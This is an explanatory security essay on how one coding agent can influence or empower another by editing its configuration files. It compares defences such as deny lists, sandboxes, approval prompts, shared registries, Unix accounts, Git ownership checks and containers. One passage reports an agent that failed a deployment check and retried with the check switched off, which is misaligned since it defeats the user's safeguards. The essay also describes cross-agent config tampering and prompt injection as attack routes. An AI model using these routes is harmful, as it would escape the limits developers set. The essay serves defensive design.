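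The differences between modes were larger in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. In three of its modes, 473, 382 and seven of the 552 possible outcomes required the user's confirmation. In OpenCode, none of the 537 possible outcomes did. These figures show what each mode permits, not how often agents do these things, and the list wasn't specifically about peers' configuration.

Even a user who sees the change may not understand its effect. The writer's prompt describes a write to a file, but the user would need to know what the reviewer will do after loading that file, perhaps a week later. The writer's program may not have that information. The file could also change again after the approval. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which proposes a way to confine compromised coding agents, therefore ties each approval to the specific file and action the user saw, and makes it valid for only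 one use.

The reply is strongest when the program about to load the file is the one that asks for consent. If the reviewer's program showed the developer what had changed in its configuration since the last session, and waited for approval before loading it, the developer could judge the change before it took effect. This would work no matter which program had made the change, provided that such prompts were rare enough for people to keep reading them.

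### "Version control will reveal it"

If a configuration file is tracked in Git, Git can show exactly which lines changed and restore the old version. This is a good defence if someone reviews the change before any agent loads the file. If a team reviews every configuration change and runs its more powerful agents only on the reviewed version, other agents effectively can't influence those agents through the file.

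On one developer's machine, the reviewer can usually load a file seconds after the writer saves it, before anyone has recorded the change or looked at it. Git also doesn't track files outside the project, or files that the developer has told it to ignore. Restoring the old settings won't undo a message the reviewer has already sent or a page it has already published. In MITRE's report, Biba discusses a policy that, like version control, makes improper changes apparent without preventing them, and considers it poorly suited to computer systems.

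The history may not show who was responsible, either. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines records from a financial technology start-up where agents worked through people's accounts. During one phase of the project, agent sessions submitted every approval that one developer's account gave to colleagues' proposed changes, and 71 changes entered the main version of the code with no other approval. Nobody could tell from the record whether the developer or the session made the decision. This is one account at one company, but the problem has the same cause as in the web shop, which is that people and agents share an identity. Giving agents their own accounts would help.

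Activity logs have a similar weakness if each covers only one agent. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on scientific supercomputers, describes sequences in which one agent writes a file, another reads protected data and a third sends information out. Each step can look ordinary in its own log, so someone has to combine the logs to see what happened.

### "The second agent has its own sandbox"

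Sandboxing is the best of the four replies because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of action. A can still influence B, but the sandbox limits what A can gain by doing so. If the operating system keeps B out of the customer database, A can't reach the database through B, whatever B's model has read.

This works only if A can't change the limits of B's sandbox. If the sandbox reads its rules from a file that A can edit, A may be able to loosen them. Limits that an administrator sets in a protected system folder don't have this problem.

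The limits must also cover every route to the outcome. Chen and colleagues give an example from OpenCode, whose planning mode restricts the agent's file-editing tool but still lets it run terminal commands. All 537 outcomes that were possible in normal mode were still possible in planning mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes terminal commands, and only 76 of the 599 outcomes remained possible.

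Some routes lead to other machines. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) considers a sandboxed agent that can start a project's automated build and release process. That process runs on other computers, often with passwords for the live system and permission to change it, so the agent can indirectly do far more than its sandbox allows. The graph should include such a process as another dot, with its own powers.

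If B's sandbox meets these conditions and allows nothing that A couldn't already do, A gains no power from B. A developer could therefore avoid this problem by giving every agent the same tight sandbox. But people often use several agents because they want them to do different things, and C can't publish the site from inside a sandbox built for an agent that only edits code.

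## Can longer deny lists close the gap?

The simplest fix would be for every vendor to add its competitors' configuration files to the list of files its own agent may not change. This is a deny list, which names forbidden paths or actions and allows everything else in scope. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor all use deny lists within the workspace, although a match often prompts a request for approval instead of a refusal.

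A vendor can add an entry to its deny list in the next release without redesigning the agent or consulting anyone, and developers whose tools update automatically get the new rule. The rest of the project stays writable, so ordinary work continues.

Deny lists work particularly well against accidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, it misjudges the consequences, it follows a prompt injection, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its reviewing model to the first two because internal testing had produced examples of them. A careless agent doesn't search for gaps in a list, so even a short list of the most important files can stop many of its mistakes. But careless agents can be persistent. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed a deployment check and tried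 again with the check switched off.

### Counting the entries

Suppose there are n tools, and each has k paths that its peers shouldn't change. For full coverage, each tool's writer-side list needs the k paths of each of the other n − 1 tools. Across all the tools, that makes:

**Writer-side entries for peers = n(n − 1)k**

If five tools have four paths each, and each tool's deny list must cover the other four tools, the lists need 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 entries in total. A sixth tool raises the total to 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. Of the 40 new entries, 20 go into the new tool's own list to cover the other five tools. The other 20 go into competitors' products, because each of the five must add the new tool's four paths. The new tool's vendor can't make those changes itself, and its users remain exposed until all five competitors have shipped them.

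With reader-side checks, each program guards only the k paths it loads, so the total is nk. The sixth tool adds four checks, all in its own product.

| Tools (four paths each) | Writer-side entries for peers | Reader-side checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 120 | 24 |
| 30 | 3,480 | 120 |

Four paths per tool is a fairly low estimate. Galster and colleagues tabulated the project configuration of five agents and named a file or folder in 30 cells. Some mechanisms share a file, so there are about 26 distinct locations, or roughly five per agent. Each location has to appear in the other four agents' deny lists, so the five agents would need about 100 entries in total. This count excludes settings in the home folder.

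However, one entry can cover a whole folder, so if every vendor kept all its configuration in a single folder, five tools would need only 20 entries. The total would still grow roughly with the square of the number of tools, and other companies would still have to add half the entries for each new tool to their own products.

Few developers use five agents. In the same study, only 1.8% of the projects had configuration for three or more. Two tools with four paths each need eight entries, which a developer could write by hand. But a vendor doesn't know which tools each customer has, so to protect them all it has to list every agent that any of them might install. JetBrains' editors alone can connect to dozens.

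### What happens to a forgotten file

The formula also assumes that every vendor knows about every tool. But a vendor may not know about an agent that a company built for itself, or about a new kind of configuration file that a familiar agent gained last week.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), list eight principles for designing protection. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that designers of any large system will overlook something. When access requires permission, nobody can reach the overlooked object, and someone who needs it soon complains. A deny list leaves it open to everyone, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake.

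In the web shop, a vendor would hear the same day if it forgot to let the writer change product images. It probably wouldn't hear about a failure to protect a new editor's settings, because the writer would go on adding discount codes without trouble.

Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and designers of coding agents have a good reason to break this one. Programming involves creating files that nobody has named in advance, so an agent that needed permission for each new file would be tiresome to use. Granting permission for whole folders, such as those for source code and tests, is more practical, but someone has to choose the folders for each project.

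MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses has included *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", since 2006. The entry covers protection that relies on a list of forbidden inputs when the list leaves something out. MITRE notes that developers may use such lists as a quick fix instead of addressing the cause. It advises them to treat a match as a sign of suspicious activity, and to rely on other mechanisms that recognise acceptable input. By that standard, a deny list is reasonable only as a second layer of protection.

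XStream, a library that converts a program's data to XML text and back, used a deny list of data types that were dangerous to load. Its maintainers stopped using the list by default in version 1.4.18 because, according to Tenable's *CVE-2021-39154*, it "cannot be secured for general purpose". stack.watch, a site that tracks software flaws, dates that record to August 2021. The flaw did not affect users who had followed the advice to allow only the types they needed.

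The software company Atlassian still supports deny lists for XStream, mainly because they make it easier to move old applications to a safer set-up. It recommends watching for unexpected data types and planning a move to an allowlist. That move is easier for XStream's users than it would be for agent vendors, because a program's authors generally know which types it should receive.

### Files that are both work and configuration

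Some files that belong on a deny list are also files that an agent should edit. A build script is part of the project's code, but it also determines what runs on the machine of anyone who builds the project. Instruction files are an even more common case. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 4,463 of the 4,738 GitHub projects that had any configuration for coding agents. A developer may well ask the writer to update such a file after changing how the tests run.

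A list entry applies to the whole file, so it either stops the writer from doing its job or lets it add anything, which the reviewer may then follow. In a structured file, a program could be more selective, for example by letting an agent change the list of packages but not the commands that run during installation. But it would need to parse every peer's files and keep up as their formats changed. This is easier for the program that loads the file, because it already parses the format. Claude Code and Codex, for example, refuse particular settings from a project. For free text in an instruction file, neither the program that checks the write nor the one that loads the file can reliably separate harmless lines from harmful ones.

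### How often the checks have needed repair

Even a complete deny list works only if the program recognises the files on it. Public records of security flaws, usually numbered as CVEs, show that both Cursor and Claude Code have had to fix how they recognise these files several times.

Some of the repairs extended protection to files that didn't exist yet. Cursor already required approval for edits to existing hidden files, and version 1.3.9 also required it for creating new ones, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54130 Detail* (2025), published on 4 August by the US government's vulnerability database. Anthropic made much the same repair to Claude Code six months later. Its sandbox had protected a settings file only if the file existed when the session started, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), dated 6 February. Rules for new files matter because most projects start without these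 files. Only 101 of the 4,738 projects in the dataset by Galster and colleagues contained hooks.

Other repairs were needed because one file can have several names, which is the problem the title *Names Are Not Objects* describes. Many computers treat capital and small letters in file names as equivalent, Windows accepts alternative forms of the same path, and a symbolic link is a small file that points to another file. A check that compares paths as text can therefore miss a match that the operating system would recognise.

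Tenable's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), published on 3 October, reports that Cursor 1.7 corrected how the editor handled letter case when it checked for sensitive files. Cursor's command-line agent needed the same correction separately, and the developers had written but not yet released it when RedGem's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) appeared, also on 3 October. A month later, MITRE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) described a related fault on Windows. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-64108* explains that Cursor 2.0 fixed it by converting paths to a standard form during the check. NVD classifies the flaw behind another Cursor fix from that November as faulty handling of path names.

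Claude Code 1.0.120 fixed deny rules that didn't account for symbolic links, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829*. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), published in February 2026, describes another fix to how deny rules handled these links. Two more records from the same day, OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), describe improvements to how Claude Code checks shell commands that write to protected folders.

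Changes elsewhere in a product can also weaken a rule that used to work. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32018* (2025) describes a Cursor update that accidentally widened the set of paths the agent could write to automatically. Version 0.48.7 corrected this in April 2025. According to the record, misuse was highly impractical and the user could still see the edit. *CVE-2025-64110*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes how a new list of files the agent shouldn't read could cancel an older one in Cursor versions before 2.0.

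In most of these cases, more entries would not have helped, because the vendor already meant to protect the file and the fault was in how the program applied the rule. Every entry for another tool's file also depends on the same checks, so a weakness in them can affect the whole list.

The records don't show how often anyone misused these flaws, and a long series of fixes can reflect close scrutiny and diligent maintenance. The records are also incomplete. The security vendor Backslash Security points out that Cursor publishes some advisories without a CVE number, and that teams which freeze a tool at one version can go months without fixes.

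Checks made by the tool that reads the settings also need repairs. Intruder reports that before version 2.1.75, Claude Code on Windows loaded system-wide settings without checking who owned their folder or who could write to it. The advisory, listed by OSV as *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx* (2026), is dated 17 April. The flaw mattered only on computers that several people shared, and one vendor could fix it in one product.

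### A registry shared by vendors

Vendors could avoid much of the duplicated work by sharing a registry. Each would publish a machine-readable list of its own configuration paths, and every agent would load the combined registry. Five vendors with four paths each would then maintain 20 entries instead of 80, and a sixth would add four. No vendor would have to look up a competitor's paths, and a new tool's configuration files would be protected from the other agents as soon as those agents loaded the updated registry.

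No such registry seems to be in use. The nearest thing is the table that Galster and colleagues compiled to detect which agents a project uses. One researcher reviewed the documentation of the five agents, and two others checked the results. The table shows why such a list needs upkeep, since Cursor had already replaced one of its instruction formats with AGENTS.md.

Publishing the paths would reveal little, because most are already in public manuals. Saltzer and Schroeder argue in any case that protection shouldn't depend on an attacker's ignorance of how it works. A registry fits less easily with another of their principles, that designers should minimise the mechanisms all users depend on. Anyone who could delete a registry entry would remove that protection from every agent at once. The agents would therefore need to load the registry from a source that none of them could change, which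 is itself a reader-side check.

A registry would still miss tools whose makers never registered them, including a company's internal scripts. It also wouldn't help an agent recognise a file under another name, or decide what to do with a file it has good reason to edit.

### A rule for all hidden folders

A broader rule could protect tools that nobody has registered. On macOS and Linux, many programs keep their settings in hidden files and folders, whose names begin with a dot. An agent could treat everything with such a name as configuration, much as Cursor's approval rule did in 2025. The rule would cover a new tool from its first day if the tool followed this naming convention.

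Most do follow it. Of the 30 cells in the table by Galster and colleagues, 27 contain a hidden file or folder. The other three contain only instruction files with ordinary names, such as AGENTS.md, but instruction files are by far the most common kind of configuration. The rule would also catch ordinary work. For example, projects on GitHub define their automated builds in a hidden folder, and a developer may reasonably ask an agent to repair a build definition. Vendors could add instruction files to the rule and exempt build definitions, but then they would be maintaining a list again.

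### Approval for every such write

Agents could ask the developer to approve each of these writes instead of blocking them. This helps less when the developer has many other prompts to answer, because people who see a lot of prompts tend to stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

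Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces the prompts, and people might be more careful with their own projects than with a paid task. But a write to another tool's configuration looks much less alarming than a clearly dangerous command, so there is no obvious reason to expect developers to catch it more often.

Many users also avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

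Claude Code's users rejected 3% of individual permission prompts, but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Many of those plans were probably rejected for reasons other than security, such as not being what the developer wanted. Even so, the higher rate suggests that people pay attention when a question is infrequent and clearly concerns their work.

Prompts about configuration could be infrequent if they left out instruction files. They would still cover the configuration that takes effect without a model's judgement, namely settings, hooks and tool-server definitions. In the dataset by Galster and colleagues, these three types account for 712 of 15,591 configuration items, or less than 5%, while instruction files account for 61%. These figures count items, not edits, so they are only a rough guide to how often prompts would appear.

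The tool also has to ask before the change reaches disk. A copy of Cursor's documentation posted on Tech Dev Notes (2026) warns that if automatic reloading is on, an agent's changes might run before the developer can review them.

In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewing model in auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, and the rate didn't change with the length of the session. It missed more, 17%, in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

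A person or model can review a write only if the agent program sends it to them. In the original design of auto mode, edits inside the project went ahead without review by the model. Claude Code now sends writes for review if they affect protected paths, but it uses its own list to decide which paths are protected. The reviewing model's default rules also required it to block changes to "the agent's own permission config", which leaves only the more general rules to cover a peer agent's configuration.

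## What did multi-user operating systems and containers learn about sharing?

Designers of shared computers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. One machine could serve a whole university department, so they had to keep one person's programs from damaging another's files. Unix, the family of operating systems that includes macOS and that Linux imitates, solves this with user accounts. Accounts protect people from each other fairly well but do little to protect one person's programs from each other, and coding agents are usually one person's programs.

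### One account, many programs

Unix stores an owner and a group of accounts with each file, along with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the account running the program with the file's owner and group. These basic rules give all programs run by the same account the same access to the file.

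In the web shop, this stops a colleague with another account on the same computer from changing the developer's settings. It doesn't stop the writer from changing the reviewer's settings, because both agents run under the developer's account.

The developer could mark the reviewer's settings as read-only, which would prevent some accidents. But a file's owner can change its permissions, and the kernel treats every program running under the owner's account as the owner. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this difficulty in 1975, using a hypothetical user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever access a file, one must check O'Hara's current permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

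Programs under one account may also be able to inspect each other while they run. *Yama*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes this as a troubling weakness, because someone who took over a chat program could go on to extract credentials from the same person's browser or remote login sessions. The page covers an optional part of Linux, also called Yama, that limits such inspection. In its restricted mode, a program can by default inspect only the programs it started, directly or indirectly. Stricter modes reserve inspection for administrators or block it altogether.

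Yama would help stop one coding agent from reading passwords and keys in another's memory. But even its restricted mode would let an editor inspect an agent that the editor had started, and none of its modes stops one agent from writing to another's configuration files.

### A folder that everyone can write to

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended minimising the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, a principle known as least common mechanism. They argued that any shared mechanism needs very careful design because it can carry information from one user to another, and that it has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying one or a few.

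They applied this to the choice between building a new function into the supervisor, the part of the operating system that all users share, and putting it in a library that each user runs separately. They preferred the library, because users who don't trust the function can replace their own copy or do without it.

Unix's shared temporary folder shows how much care a common mechanism can need. Programs store short-lived files there, and every account can write to it. Permission to write to a folder normally includes permission to delete and rename the files in it, no matter who owns them. Without a further rule, any user could delete everyone else's temporary files.

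The sticky bit is a mark on a folder. When it is set, each file in the folder can be deleted or renamed only by the file's owner, the folder's owner or an administrator.

One user could still create a file or link under a name that another user's program was about to use. Ubuntu's *File handling* calls the version with links a long-standing class of security issues, and explains that modern releases of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, restrict which links a program can follow in sticky folders that everyone can write to. Sysctl Explorer's *protected_regular* describes a similar Linux rule for ordinary files. A program may ask to create a file in such a folder when someone else already has a file there with that name. With the rule on, the kernel refuses to open the existing file unless it belongs to the folder's owner. The rule is still in the Linux kernel documentation for version 6.19.

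The sticky bit and the later rules all depend on each user having a separate account. If two agents run under one account, the kernel treats each as the owner of the other's temporary files. Codex's default sandbox, for example, lets it write to temporary folders, where the sticky bit does not protect its files from another agent under the same account. Giving each agent its own temporary folder would be closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, if each agent's sandbox kept it out of the others' folders.

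### OpenSSH: who could have written this file?

The sticky bit limits what users can do to a shared folder. Some Unix programs also have reader-side checks.

OpenSSH is the most common software for logging in to a Unix computer over a network. Users can keep a list in their home folder of the keys that may open their account. *RHEL 09 255160*, a security rule for Red Hat's version of Linux, warns that anyone else who can change a user's OpenSSH files may be able to log in as that user. The OpenSSH server therefore checks the list before relying on it. The code that Watson (2014), in *user-group-modes.patch*, adapted for Debian, another version of Linux, contains these steps:

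1. Check that the list is an ordinary file.
2. Check that it belongs to the user or to a system account.
3. Check that no other user can write to it.
4. Repeat the checks on ownership and writing for the folders above it, because someone who can write to a folder may be able to replace a file inside.

If the list fails a check, the server won't use it. These checks are on by default. The OpenSSH manual, as quoted on Stack Exchange, explains that "novices sometimes accidentally leave their directory or files world-writable". The program that a user runs to connect to other computers applies similar checks to its own settings file and stops with an error if they fail.

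OpenSSH's original rule rejects any file that a group can write to. This caused trouble on Debian, where by default each user has a personal group that can write to the user's new files. Watson's patch accepts such a file if the group's only member is the file's owner, since nobody else could have used the group's permission. OpenSSH's maintainers rejected the change, but Debian still applies it.

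A coding agent can use the same kind of check. Claude Code on Windows lacked one for its system-wide settings until Anthropic fixed the problem.

### Privileged programs: who started this, and with what power?

Some Unix programs have more power than the people who start them. An ordinary user can't edit the system's password file, for example, but can run a program that changes their own entry in it.

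When a user starts a program, it receives environment variables, which are named values that can affect how it runs. Some of them influence the loader, which finds the code libraries the program needs. If the loader followed all of these variables for a privileged program, the user could choose code that would run with the program's extra power. This would be another confused deputy problem, with the user's choice of library in place of Hardy's output file.

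*ld.so(8)*, the Linux manual page for the loader, explains how Linux prevents this. The kernel passes the loader a value indicating whether the program needs special care, typically because it runs with the rights of an account other than the one that started it. For such a program, the loader enters secure-execution mode, in which it ignores or limits the caller's choices and removes the variables that set them, so the program never receives those variables.

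The loader still allows some requests, with restrictions. It loads an extra library at a caller's request only if the library is in a standard system folder and has a particular permission bit set. It provides debugging output only if a certain file exists in a system folder where ordinary callers can't create files.

The manual lists 22 variables that the loader treats this way, so the loader relies on a deny list of its own. Like the lists in coding agents, this one has needed additions, and according to the manual, the loader began to ignore several of the variables only in later versions. But the loader's developers can add a variable in one place, and the change then protects every privileged program that uses the new version.

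This check is useful because it applies whenever the program has power that its caller may lack, whether or not there is any reason to suspect the caller. Coding agents could follow the same principle by accepting fewer settings from locations that a less powerful agent can write to.

Linux usually detects such a difference in power by comparing accounts, but according to the manual, a security module can also turn on secure-execution mode. In principle, if a security module detected the difference between two agents' sandboxes, Linux could apply this mode when one agent starts the other under the same account. This would protect the second agent from the first one's environment variables but not from changes to its configuration files.

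### Git: whose repository is this?

A Git repository contains a project and its history, and it can also contain settings and hooks that affect what Git does. Git used to load these even from a repository that belonged to another user. Git's developers explained that on a shared computer, if a user's terminal displayed information from Git, just moving into a folder that someone else had prepared could compromise the user's account.

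Git's ownership check dates from March 2022, according to the project's records. It appeared in version 2.35.2, and the developers also added it to older versions as far back as 2.30, according to the Psychoinformatics knowledge base. Git now compares the owner of the repository's top folder with the account running Git. If they differ, Git by default refuses to read the repository's settings or run its hooks, according to its documentation.

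Users can list repositories to exempt. A related setting controls whether Git automatically uses a less common kind of repository. Git accepts values for that setting only from protected locations, so an untrusted repository can't change the rule that applies to it. Claude Code and Codex use the same approach when they ignore certain choices in a project's settings.

Git's ownership check is coarser than OpenSSH's. To keep Git fast, the developers chose not to check every folder between the user's current location and the top of the repository. An exemption is also broad, because it covers the whole repository regardless of who wrote each setting.

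The developers called the new default "obviously incompatible with the concept of shared repositories", in which several people legitimately write to a folder that only one of them can own. They added the exemptions to make such sharing possible again.

### What would separate accounts change?

All of these checks can work exactly as intended and still miss a change that the writer makes to the reviewer's configuration:

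| Program | What it asks | When both agents use the developer's account | When each agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | Could another user have changed this file? | No, so it accepts the file | Yes, if the writer's account can write to it, so it rejects the file |
| Linux's loader | Does this program have power that its caller may lack? | Usually no, so it follows the caller's settings | Yes, if the writer starts the reviewer through a program that switches accounts, so it limits those settings |
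| Git | Does this repository belong to someone else? | No, so it loads the repository's settings | Yes, for any agent that doesn't own it, so it refuses unless the user has made an exemption |

If the developer gives the writer and the reviewer separate accounts, the developer can block the writer from the reviewer's home folder, which holds its personal settings and credentials. Neither agent can inspect the other's memory unless it has administrator powers. Each new file belongs to the account of the agent that created it, and it keeps that owner when another agent edits it, so ownership alone doesn't show who wrote each line.

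Sharing the project takes more work. The developer can put both agents in a group and let that group write to the code. If the reviewer's program then applied OpenSSH's test to its configuration, it would reject every file the group could write to. Even Debian's more lenient version would reject them, because the group has more than one member. The developer would have to keep the configuration in a place the writer couldn't change.

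That is difficult inside a project folder. If the writer can add files to the folder, it can normally delete or replace those already there, including files it isn't allowed to edit. The sticky bit would prevent this, but it would also interfere with Git and many editors, which update a file by putting a new one in its place. In a sticky folder, they can't do this to another account's file unless they run as the folder's owner. It would be simpler for the reviewer's program to load its important settings from outside the project.

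Separate accounts can also set off Git's check when nobody has done anything wrong. In *Problems with git's new safe.directory configuration option*, Whitton describes building software under a second account and finding that Git refused to work with the source code because it belonged to the first. Whitton couldn't get an exemption for that one repository to work, and found only a broader exemption for the second account, which was inconvenient to set up before each such build. If separate accounts for agents caused the same trouble, some developers would probably switch the check off.

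### What do containers separate?

A container gives a program its own view of the computer. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as "operating system virtualization combined with application software packaging". The packaging is an image, a bundle of the files a program needs to run. The kernel provides the virtualisation, and on Linux it uses a feature called namespaces to control what the programs in each container can see.

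Suppose the developer runs the writer and the reviewer in separate containers. Each container has its own file tree, so a path that leads to the reviewer's settings in one may lead to nothing in the other. Each has its own list of running programs, so the writer can't find the reviewer's process, let alone inspect it. Each can also have its own network, where the address that normally means "this computer" refers only to that container. The writer then couldn't reach the test database at its usual address unless the developer connected the two.

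This separation doesn't depend on the agents having different accounts. But containers on one machine normally share its kernel, which makes the kernel a common mechanism in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. A serious flaw in it can affect all the containers. Virtual machines each run their own kernel, so they share less.

### How do volumes and control sockets reconnect them?

Completely separate containers would be little use in the web shop, because the reviewer needs the writer's code. Developers usually solve this with a volume, a folder that they make available inside a container. If both containers have the project folder as a volume, the writer's edits immediately appear in the reviewer's files. If the reviewer's configuration is also in that folder, the writer can influence the reviewer just as it could without containers.

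The effect depends on what the developer shares. A volume that contains only source code still exposes the reviewer to the writer's code, but not to changes in the reviewer's personal settings. Sharing the whole home folder would restore most of the connections the containers removed. A volume can also be read-only for one container and writable for the other, so that files pass in only one direction.

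Volumes complicate ownership checks too. The kernel records a file's owner as a number, and two environments that share a volume may use different numbers for what a person would consider the same user. A developer's note from January 2023 on GitHub describes this problem in GitHub's automated builds. The job's folder belonged to user number 1001, but many containers run as the administrator by default, so Git treated the folder as someone else's. Conversely, two agents in different containers may run under the same user number, and an ownership check on a shared volume would then treat them as one user.

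A control socket can reconnect separated containers even when they share no project files. The socket is a connection point, often visible as a file, that programs use to send requests to a service. The software that starts and stops containers commonly has one. A developer may have good reason to make it available inside an agent's container, for example so the agent can start a test database in a fresh container.

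The agent can then ask that service to act on its behalf. Unless something restricts these requests, the agent can do whatever the service can do, which may include starting containers with access to other folders on the computer or controlling the container that a peer runs in. The service is another dot in the graph of agents and arrows, and often the most powerful one.

In Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest model of isolated users, a supervisor program keeps a table of the memory that each user's programs may reach. The isolation is complete only if those programs can't freely change the table. The service that starts a container sets its limits, so an agent with unrestricted access to that service can do something very similar to editing the table.

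### What does guidance for shared clusters recommend?

Companies often run containers for many teams or customers, called tenants, on the same group of machines, called a cluster. Kubernetes is widely used software for managing clusters. Its *Multi-tenancy* guidance for version 1.35, which later versions have replaced, explains that sharing a cluster saves money and simplifies administration but creates security and fairness problems. A tenant may also be one of several applications in the cluster, or one customer's copy of an application that many customers use.

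Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant, so administrators have to decide who the tenants are and combine several features to keep them apart. *Tenant Isolation*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes some of these features. Kubernetes namespaces, which are different from the kernel feature of the same name, divide a cluster's resources into named groups. Combined with rules on who may manage what, they separate tenants logically, while quotas limit how much computing capacity each tenant can use. But AWS considers the whole cluster "the only construct that provides a strong security boundary". On that view, tenants who need strong protection from each other should have separate clusters.

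A developer's laptop has a similar gap, since the operating system has no built-in concept of a coding agent. The developer has to decide which agents need protection from each other, then build that separation from accounts, sandboxes and containers. AWS's distinction also applies here. Separate settings folders can keep two agents organised, but they are not a security boundary if both agents can write to both folders.

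General guidance on containers predates today's coding agents. NIST's main container publication, *Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), is still in its first edition. Chainguard, which sells secure container images, reports in *Understanding NIST's latest updates on container image security* that no update is planned, and notes the guide's emphasis on special tools that protect images from compromise. Checking an image before anyone runs it is sensible for a finished application, but it helps less with a project folder, which the agents keep changing after their containers have started.

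### Tenants don't usually edit each other's files

Two customers of a hosting company normally need nothing from each other. If the company removes every connection between them, both can keep working. Any file that passes from one to the other is probably a mistake.

The writer and the reviewer work together through shared files. If the reviewer only reports problems, the developer can give it read-only access to the project. The reviewer then can't influence the writer by changing project files, but the writer can still influence the reviewer through the code the reviewer reads and runs. Once the developer asks the reviewer to fix the discount calculation, the reviewer needs write access to the same checkout code, and each agent can influence the other.

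OpenSSH can be strict about its list of login keys because hardly anyone needs a colleague to edit it. Git's developers had to allow for people who work on the same files, so they added exemptions along with the ownership check.

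## What did browser extensions and phone apps learn about sharing?

Browser extensions resemble coding agents more closely than a hosting company's customers do, because one person installs several extensions from different makers and wants them all to work on the same web pages. Phone apps also come from many makers, but they usually share less material.

### One shared space in Firefox

An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking. Until November 2017, most of the popular Firefox extensions ran with all the powers of the browser. An extension that changed the look of a button could also read the user's files, contact any website or start another program.

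These add-ons also shared one JavaScript namespace, the set of names that code uses to refer to its functions and data. Any add-on could call another's globally visible functions, change its data or replace its functions. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had long known that this caused accidents when two add-ons used the same name for different things.

An add-on with full powers might seem to gain nothing by borrowing another's. But Mozilla reviewed add-ons before publishing them, and the reviewers looked for dangerous operations in the code. Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016), in *CrossFire*, pointed out that a malicious add-on could contain no such operations and use those of other add-ons on the same computer. This is a confused deputy problem. They state the condition for it as a formula:

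**A ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ**

An attack needs a set of powers, A, and each installed add-on exposes a set of powers, C, to the other add-ons. The attack is possible if every power in A is also in at least one C. A reviewer could rule this out only by examining each add-on together with all the others a user might have.

To measure how common the problem was, Buyukkayhan and colleagues built a tool that searched add-ons' code, without running it, for paths from a globally visible name to a sensitive browser function. A person then checked the tool's reports.

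| Add-ons tested | Reports | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 most downloaded older add-ons | 115 | 81, in nine add-ons |
| 323 chosen at random from the 2,000 most popular | 351 | 255 |
| All 1,028 on Mozilla's site that used Jetpack, a newer framework | 8 | 8, in five add-ons |

In the random sample, 169 of the 255 confirmed flaws gave access to the network and 40 gave access to files. The flaws were probably concentrated in a minority of add-ons, since the tool reported nothing for at least half of the top 2,000. However, the tool could miss flaws because it didn't attempt a complete analysis of the code.

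The researchers also submitted their own harmless add-on, which used another add-on's function to open a web address they controlled. It passed Mozilla's most thorough review without a security warning, and they then withdrew it. This single test shows that such an add-on could pass, but not how often one would.

Jetpack kept the parts of add-ons separate unless a developer chose to export something. The Jetpack group had about a hundredth as many confirmed flaws per add-on as the random sample. Some of that difference may be because the sample contained only popular add-ons and Jetpack offered fewer functions. Still, Buyukkayhan and colleagues considered isolation the strongest remedy, and doubted that new developer guidelines or more careful reviews would work.

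### Chrome's design

Google introduced Chrome's extension system in 2009. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) describes its design and the Firefox study that informed it. Of 25 popular Firefox extensions, 88% needed less than the full powers they had, and 76% used unnecessarily powerful functions, which made it hard to reduce their powers without rewriting them.

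Suppose an extension converts foreign prices on shopping sites. Chrome's original design limited it in three ways:

- **Declared permissions.** The developer lists the powers the extension needs, such as contacting a site with exchange rates. The browser refuses the other powers on its list of restricted functions.
- **Separate components.** One component, the content script, reads and changes the shopping page but can't use the browser's privileged functions. Another, the core, has the declared permissions but doesn't handle the page directly. They run in separate processes and send each other copies of data.
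- **Isolated worlds.** The content script can see and change the page, but it keeps its functions and variables in memory that the page's own scripts can't reach.

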